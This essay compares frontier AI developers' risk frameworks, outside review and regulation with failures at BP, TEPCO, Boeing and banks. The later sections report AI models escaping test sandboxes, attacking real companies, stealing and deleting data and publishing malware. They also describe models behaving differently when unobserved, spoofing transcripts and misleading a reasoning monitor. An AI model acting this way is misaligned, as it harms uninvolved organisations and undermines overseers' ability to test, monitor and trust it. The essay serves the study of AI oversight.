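How much it helps to combine the four kinds of evidence depends on whether they can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose someone starts at even odds and each kind of evidence cuts the odds by a factor of three. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If a shared flaw makes the four together worth no more than one, the probability is 25%. The barriers at Macondo could also fail for a shared reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could be one such shared flaw.

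Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 less prone to escaping sandboxes in controlled tests.

Even so, Anthropic did not return to its earlier rating of "very low". It had raised the rating to "low" in August because of cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A risk system should change its ratings in response to bad news, but it is harder to tell what this change meant in practice, because the company did not slow development broadly.

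### The disputed research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more precise than the others. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so a measure of capability that normally grows 9-fold in a year would grow 81-fold.

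In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is met only if the overall pace of progress speeds up. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI's help but stays at the old rate with it, AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect a runaway process, and a steady pace suggests that the trend will continue and not accelerate. That makes sense for this purpose, though a company in that position would already depend heavily on its models for research, including safety research.

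METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has examined the risks from automated R&D with unusual access to Anthropic's data. In February, Anthropic based its judgement about these risks mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if all 16 had agreed and Anthropic had picked them at random, as many as 17% of the company's staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

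METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

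Anthropic wrote in its system card of 9 November that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a securities filing the next day, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research.

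The distinction matters because Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and a determination based on future models may not trigger that duty for its current ones. An estimate of 1.9 is also so close to 2 that measurement error could affect whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold, so it would be safer to start the extra checks somewhat below it.

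### How the frameworks compare with ERM

The table compares the main parts of ERM with the three companies' published policies.

| Part of ERM | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | Partial: described in words, and partly dependent on competitors | Partial: defines severe harm but not an acceptable probability | Partial: "acceptable" risk, with no probability |
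| Limits | Partial: thresholds call for safeguards and analysis but rarely require a halt | Exist: safeguards required at two capability levels | Exist: safety case required at critical levels |
| Independent challenge | Partial: internal critics, with outside review required in some cases | Partial: an internal advisory group makes recommendations | Partial: internal governance bodies review the response |
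| Internal audit | Partial: regular internal review and a yearly outside check of procedure | Missing from the framework | Missing from the framework |
| Board reporting | Exists, but usually after the decision | Exists: a board committee oversees decisions | No board step in the framework |

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It does not state how large a chance of such harm it accepts, which a complete risk appetite would include. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

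Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is hard to fit into the three lines model. The officer oversees and interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and approves releases, so the officer both helps make decisions and judges whether they followed the rules. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the directors, normally receive a risk report only after the officer and the chief executive have approved it. At OpenAI, the company's leaders decide after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule them.

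Anthropic has some protections that the banks lacked. It shares the full risk reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report violations anonymously. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. The Trust can ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. The yearly outside check is weaker than an audit because it covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

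Companies can also limit what outside reviewers publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than trusting only Anthropic's. Outside review can also be slow. METR's separate review of the August risk report came out almost four months after the date that report covered, and four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

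Google and OpenAI have also accepted some outside scrutiny. Both took part, with Anthropic and Meta, in a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Amodei has since announced that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. All of these arrangements are voluntary.

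### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

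A developer can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the change and the reason for it. The law therefore does more to stop a company from secretly ignoring its limits than from openly loosening them. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither state requires an independent audit.

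The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, decide in advance what risk they will accept, and give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. The tiers can be based on capabilities, so signatories do not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

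Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU is the only one of the three jurisdictions whose regulator clearly has the power to test a model. But this power doesn't guarantee routine inspection, as the FAA's reliance on Boeing showed.

Amodei has suggested that the US Congress let a federal centre decide when developers must pause training. That would take the decision away from people who gain from releasing a model.

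### Proposals for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes outside audits of frontier AI developers. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information, verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare developers' practices with recognised standards. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems at the first level to continuous verification at the fourth, which could detect a company trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

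Such a scale would help because "externally reviewed" can now mean anything from a few days of testing to months of access to internal data. It would not by itself determine who pays the auditors or what happens after a bad result. Auditors also need a standard to check against, which is difficult to set when developers have not said how much risk they accept.

### Whether to set numerical limits

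*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) found that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. The paper proposes that developers state one as a probability and a severity, for example no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It says regulators should ideally set the tolerance, as the FAA does for aircraft.

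A developer would then convert the tolerance into two kinds of measurable threshold, one for what a model can do and one for how well safeguards work. Suppose people make 200 serious attempts a year to use a model for a major attack, and an attempt that gets past the safeguards has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

200 × 0.001 × (1 − share of attempts blocked)

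If the tolerance is one attack per century, or 0.01 a year, the safeguards must block 95% of attempts. If a stronger model raises the chance of success to 1 in 200, they must block 99%. A developer that cannot reach 99% has to hold the model back or admit that it is accepting more risk. Developers can do much of this work before training ends, which would reduce the pressure to find a convenient answer just before a release.

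The objection to these risk estimates is that nobody knows the inputs, such as the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. If that chance is ten times the estimate, safeguards that block 95% of attempts would allow one successful attack per decade instead of one per century. Developers can't get the numbers from experience either. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show from the record alone that its annual probability is below 1%, and developers replace their best models within months.

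Expert judgement varies widely too. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) put it at 0.38%. The two groups remained far apart after long discussions.

Anthropic prefers to ask developers for a strong argument that a model is safe, because it considers fixed lists of controls too rigid for a technology that changes quickly. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

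*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review hosted by Oxford, sorts problems into three groups: those caused by a lack of scientific consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies fail to apply what is already agreed. This distinction helps explain why the dispute is hard to settle. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe seems to belong mostly to the first group. Deciding how much risk is acceptable, however, is a choice about values, so it does not have to wait for better measurement.

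Ziosi and colleagues also give priority to a safety standard over ISO 31000. The safety standard defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, while ISO 31000 defines it in terms of objectives. The difference matters for numerical limits because a tolerance based on what a developer can afford to lose would leave out most of the harm from a catastrophe.

The earlier cases partly support both sides. Boeing's strict numerical limit did not prevent the crashes, but it let investigators show exactly where the reasoning had gone wrong. TEPCO had no agreed probability and in practice treated the danger as zero. Campos and colleagues similarly argue that an AI developer that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has put a number on it.

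Numerical limits seem most useful now for misuse, where developers can measure some of the inputs, such as how often safeguards fail under attack. For misalignment, a single figure would probably overstate what anyone knows. A developer could still publish a range and say in advance what it will do if the range includes its limit. With a tolerance of 1% and an estimate between 0.1% and 10%, for example, it would have to decide whether to delay release until it has better evidence or release the model and wait for that evidence while people use it.

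## Which failure patterns carry over to frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers have not had a disaster on the scale of Macondo or Fukushima, but they have had smaller failures that show whether they have the same weaknesses. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests.

### Models that attacked real systems during tests

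On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw. They had then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, investigated at OpenAI for six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 AI agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. They were apparently trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

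Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. It found three the next day, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

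All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and neither company noticed. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because the exercises were meant to measure what they could do.

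| Model | What it did | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet investigated in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | No, although its reasoning recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | No |
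| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, after recognising that the target was real |

Mythos 5 made the greatest effort. To publish its software on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, it needed an account, which required an email address. It tried to find money for a phone number so it could register an email address, failed, and eventually found a free email provider that worked. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

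In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points mid-transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped in the original run, kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

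Misconfiguration also can't explain an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. The Next Web attributes the incidents to a weakness in the supply of tests rather than to separate failures by each model, because one vendor built all four of Anthropic's exercises. A shared vendor explains why the models could reach the internet, but not why most of them kept attacking.

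The developers' response compares well with the earlier cases. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so it could probably have kept quiet. It notified them within days, encouraged other developers to search their own records, and published the transcript of the worst case. It also publicly corrected its diagnosis and gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. BP did not file the required internal report on its March 2010 kick. However, Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, by which time the January incident had gone unnoticed for about half a year.

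### The seven patterns at AI developers

| Pattern | Counterpart at AI developers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A classification removes the hazard from view | Treating a test environment as isolated, or a model as below a threshold | Already observed |
| A reassuring indicator measures something else | Good behaviour in tests | Already observed |
| Limits are absent, moved or not enforced | Weaker commitments to pause | Already observed |
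| The checker depends on the checked | Evaluators who need the developer's permission | Plausible, but no known suppressed warning |
| Action waits for more study | Leaving out dangers that nobody can measure well | Already observed for persuasion, a poor fit for cyberattacks |
| Risk is lost between organisations | Developers and test vendors misunderstand each other | Already observed |
| Safeguards fail together | One piece of faulty reasoning misleads both a model and its monitor | Already observed |

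A weakness is "already observed" if developers' own documents or outside reviews show that it exists, even if it has not caused a catastrophe.

### Calling a test isolated

Anthropic and Irregular both considered the exercises isolated, so neither checked every route to the internet or watched the runs as they happened. The "fully hedged" label on UBS's bonds similarly gave people little reason to look further. Anthropic acknowledged that an exercise with only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk, and now wants test environments to meet the same security standard as its other systems.

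Capability thresholds also depend on classification. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examine five developers' policies from 2023 to 2025. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. They point out that a test shows only the least a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Several developers nevertheless write as if a model could do no more than it did in testing. A developer that wrongly places a model below a threshold applies weaker safeguards, however carefully it carries them out. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS likewise led to weaker safeguards.

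### What a passed test is worth

Anthropic tested these models before release but did not find misalignment this severe. It had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Boeing's simulator tests similarly left out the alarms that would accompany a real sensor failure.

Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only under observation will pass, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. METR (2026) named this as its main disagreement with Anthropic in a March 2026 review of the company's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6.

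The effect on a low-risk finding can be large. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model always passes the test. A misaligned one fails 90% of the time if it does not recognise the test, and always passes if it does. Let *r* be the chance that it recognises the test. Then a misaligned model passes with probability

*r* + 0.1 × (1 − *r*)

and Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model which has passed is misaligned anyway.

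| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

A pass cuts the risk by a factor of nine with no recognition, but barely changes it at 90% recognition. Repeating the test helps little if the model recognises either all versions or none. In the 50% row, ten passes instead of one would lower the risk only from 5.8% to 5.3%. A developer can still justify a low rating, but needs other evidence, such as monitoring of real use or examination of the model's internal workings.

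In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 made the opposite error and treated the real internet as a test. This makes bad test results hard to interpret as well. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these results don't show how often they would do the same on the real internet.

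### Revising the limits

Developers have to revise their frameworks, because the first versions date from 2023 and describe a technology that has since changed enormously. But it is hard to tell a justified revision from one made because a limit had become inconvenient. It helps to ask whether the reason for the change concerns the danger itself or the burden of complying. Evidence that a danger is smaller than expected can justify a looser limit. A company that loosens a limit only because complying has become harder is accepting more risk than before, even if it has a good argument for doing so.

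Anthropic's policy has gone through several changes that differ in this respect.

| Change | Reason concerns | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety levels come to mean sets of safeguards instead of levels of capability | Clarity | None |
| By March 2025, no more commitment to plan its finances for a pause | Not clear | A pause becomes harder to carry out |
| February 2026, no more general commitment to pause | Cost of stopping while competitors continue | Looser |
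| July 2026, research threshold counts only a faster overall pace | What the threshold should detect | Narrower |

The new meaning of "safety level" was an improvement, and even Collman and colleagues considered it useful. They were more concerned about the missing plan for a pause, because Anthropic's had been the only framework of the five to include one. A pause is more expensive for a company that hasn't arranged its contracts and finances for it, which gives the company a stronger reason to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic did later drop its promise, but this doesn't prove that the lack of a plan was the cause.

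Anthropic justified the February change by arguing that its competitors would not stop, so by its own account it was loosening under pressure. That argument may be right, but Credit Suisse's staff also had a reasonable argument for a milder stress scenario, and the bank was still less safe afterwards.

July's change is harder to judge. Its rationale was sensible, but it narrowed the threshold around the time that, in METR's view, Anthropic's models may already have crossed it. Silicon Valley Bank also changed a measure that was causing trouble, and its breach disappeared. Anthropic, however, still told investors in November that it had met the threshold. Such revisions would be easier to trust if companies reported the old measure alongside the new one, as the banks could have done.

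### Who checks the developers

Developers run most safety tests themselves or hire vendors to build them. Outside evaluators review some of the results, but only on terms the developer agrees to. METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much those terms can vary.

| METR's work at Anthropic | Access | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk, published 20 October 2026 | The company's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
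| Assessment of AI research, published 5 November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Team inside the company, announced 15 October 2026 | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto over the risk analysis |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact, and that the company's comments led only to minor changes. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that METR's newer team has six members, with company hardware and office space. In November, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

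Boeing's authorised representatives depended on the company for their pay and promotion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, but it still depends on developers for access, and an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not be given access again.

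So far METR has been willing to criticise a developer despite the risk of losing access. In May 2026, it wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). METR criticised the sample size and wording of the staff survey behind that conclusion, and thought the argument had overlooked ways AI could greatly speed up research. No public evidence shows that dependence on developers has suppressed a warning about a frontier model. But a suppressed warning might never become public, which is why the right to disclose redactions matters.

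### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would make some of these voluntary arrangements compulsory. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Amodei suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and that the government have the power to block training or releases. He opposes stopping development altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

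An earlier Anthropic proposal, from June, addressed who chooses the evaluators. According to The Decoder, it would require each developer to have at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and would use a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping". If each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, a company that can consult five and publish the best result has a 67% chance of getting an approval (1 − 0.8⁵).

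David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates. This can happen when rules impose costs that only large companies can afford. A $20 million audit takes 0.1% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion, but 10% at one that brings in $200 million. A compulsory wait could also protect the leading developer, because its competitors can't catch up if everyone has to slow down equally.

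Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, shares the suspicion about motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the race when it called for a slower one, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that competition encourages recklessness and that regulation can change companies' behaviour, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Sacks, by contrast, would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

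Liability works well for frequent, moderate harm, because a company that keeps paying compensation has a reason to make its product safer. It is much weaker against tail risks, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, however large the damage, and because courts act only after the harm.

The commercial motive is real, but it does not show that the proposal is bad. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day. A rule designed only to preserve one company's lead would be unlikely to win its main rivals' support, though all three have an interest in keeping out newcomers. Exempting small developers would reduce that problem, as would having a regulator assign the evaluators. Lawmakers would also have to keep the regulator from depending on developers the way the FAA came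 to depend on Boeing to explain what was new about Boeing's own aircraft.

A more basic objection is that auditors don't yet have much to audit. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers also rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. This is a good reason to prefer evaluators inside companies to a formal audit for now, because the evaluators can follow up whatever looks suspicious instead of checking a list.

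### Waiting for better science

TEPCO kept its plant running without extra protection while engineers studied the tsunami forecast. The closest parallel in AI is a developer that names a danger but leaves it out of its commitments until the danger is better understood. Anthropic did this in its March 2025 policy with highly persuasive models, describing the capability as "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". Collman and colleagues objected that a developer could leave out persuasion if it had shown that the risk was small, but not merely because it did not understand the risk. Leaving out a risk for that reason is close to what TEPCO did when it gave the disputed forecast no weight in setting its design height.

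The pattern fits cyberattacks poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that they slowed reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, to improve safety after the test incidents. They took this temporary precaution, of a kind TEPCO never took, even though, as Cotra's argument implies, nobody could measure the underlying risk with confidence.

### Gaps between companies and shared weaknesses

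Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. BP and Transocean had a similar gap between their safety systems at Macondo, although they at least had a document meant to bridge it. After the incident with Irregular, Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

Information moved unusually well between competitors in this case. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start searching two days later, whereas Transocean's report of its North Sea near miss never reached its own crew in the Gulf. Commercial secrecy could still limit sharing elsewhere, because Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings may also hide evidence that would help other developers improve safety.

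The incidents also showed how safeguards can share a weakness. Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the attacks. One type, an AI system that reviews a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's mistaken argument that the environment was simulated and the attack harmless.

Other layers did better in these checks. Anthropic's new monitors that can block actions immediately reliably caught the behaviour, and the filters on its public Fable 5 model would have stopped all three attacks the company studied in depth. But the company had deliberately left the filters off for the exercises, so isolation was the only barrier between an AI system instructed to attack and the rest of the internet.

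### Where the comparison is weak

Banks, aircraft manufacturers and oil companies have long records of losses, but AI developers have no record of catastrophes from which to estimate their probability. They do have near misses, which they can find by looking. Anthropic's first review found 6 harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including even one harmful run, so a sample can easily miss a rare failure. The rate is a poor guide to future risk because it depends on how many exercises had an open connection.

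Developers also replace AI models within months. An airline can learn about an aircraft over decades, but when Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5, it already had newer models that behaved differently. Frequent replacement makes old evidence less useful, but it also lets a developer correct a fault faster than Boeing can rebuild a fleet. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally decreased from one released model to the next.

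The biggest difference is that an AI model, unlike a tsunami, can change its behavior when it is tested. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. In the OpenAI case, noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so investigators could not rely even on the record of what had happened. None of the six companies faced a hazard that could falsify its own data.

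MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, explains the danger with a distinction from refineries. An evident failure, such as a large leak, is noticeable in normal operation. A hidden failure, such as a stuck emergency valve, goes unnoticed until someone needs the valve. Training a model until it stops misbehaving in tests may remove the misbehaviour, or it may teach the model to conceal it, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

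Harm from AI may also fall on people who have no connection to the developer. The BP and TEPCO accidents harmed outsiders too, but local people could at least know they lived near an oil well or a reactor. The company whose database Mythos 5 entered had no role in the exercise. Its security scanner had installed new software from a public repository, as it routinely did. Such outsiders can't bargain with the developer over safety, and they may not learn of the harm unless the developer tells them.

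Frontier AI developers are, however, more open about risk than the institutions that failed. They publish long system cards that describe their models' faults, and their leaders discuss catastrophe in public. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could make the risks worse. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

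At Boeing, by contrast, engineers' doubts about MCAS did not reach the project's chief engineer. It is therefore unlikely that an AI disaster would happen because nobody had told the leaders that catastrophe was possible. A specific warning about a particular model could still fail to reach them, and they could easily agree with a general warning but find it hard to act on. If the developers fail, they seem most likely to fail on the last of the four questions, whether they act in time, as TEPCO and the two later banks did.

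### Old lessons or a new kind of hazard

Researchers disagree about whether the history of industrial accidents is a good guide to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is, using an approach from systems safety, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including managers, incentives and users, and not of any single part. A benchmark score or an alignment test describes only the model, and even a good model can cause harm if an organisation uses it badly.

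One example is an American healthcare algorithm meant to find the patients who most needed extra care. It used past medical spending as a measure of illness. Black patients had less spent on them for equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Its developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their chosen measure concealed it. The algorithm did not use advanced AI, but the misleading measure still affected people's care.

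Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on hypothetical AI catastrophe, especially where it draws attention away from harm caused by existing systems. They want developers to appoint senior safety staff, trace who is responsible for each requirement, and reward people who habitually raise criticisms. They also warn against audits and documents that become rituals without evidence that they improve safety.

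The MIRI writers think the AI field lacks the understanding that mature risk management depends on. Collman and colleagues compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who has to avoid the mines the detector can find, improve the detector, and allow for the mines it misses. They found that most frameworks attempted the first task, a few made some progress on the second, and hardly any attempted the third. None stated how much risk would remain after all the safeguards, or how the company would estimate it.

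The former ExxonMobil engineer compares the risk of extinction from AI with risks that other fields have accepted. A well-run refinery routinely accepts at most roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1-in-270 chance of losing the crew. During the development of the atomic bomb, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was higher than 3 in a million. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The lower figure is almost 17,000 times Compton's limit.

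The engineer concedes that this comparison is rough, because the survey covers the whole field over a long period, not one company's project in one year, and leaves out the benefits of AI. The survey's numbers are also opinions, while Compton's colleagues could calculate the physics. But the MIRI writers see the reliance on opinion as part of the problem, because they think a company that can't calculate the risk should not proceed.

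Their picture of mature industries is too flattering. BP was an experienced oil company, yet its Macondo team rated the cost of losing well control as only medium. NASA published a limit of 1 in 270, but according to the same engineer, about 1% of crewed launches fail, almost three times that rate. Decades of data and good causal models make sound risk management possible but don't guarantee it. Some of the criticism of AI frameworks is also out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced the versions that Collman and colleagues reviewed.

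Kroll and colleagues seem right about how organisations fail. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been isolated as intended, and a safety engineer from any older industry would have told it to check the connection. But they go too far in rejecting hypothetical catastrophes, because every tail risk is hypothetical until it happens, as a tsunami above 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi was in 2008. The incidents also involved a system that used faulty reasoning to justify continuing, and that reasoning then misled the monitor checking it. Older industries offer little help with this problem.

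The two groups disagree less about what to do than about theory. A developer can check its network connections, protect its critics and name the person responsible for each safeguard without settling whether AI could cause human extinction. The decision whether to also stop building stronger models depends on that question, and justifying a stop takes much stronger evidence than justifying the other measures, as justifying a shutdown did at TEPCO.
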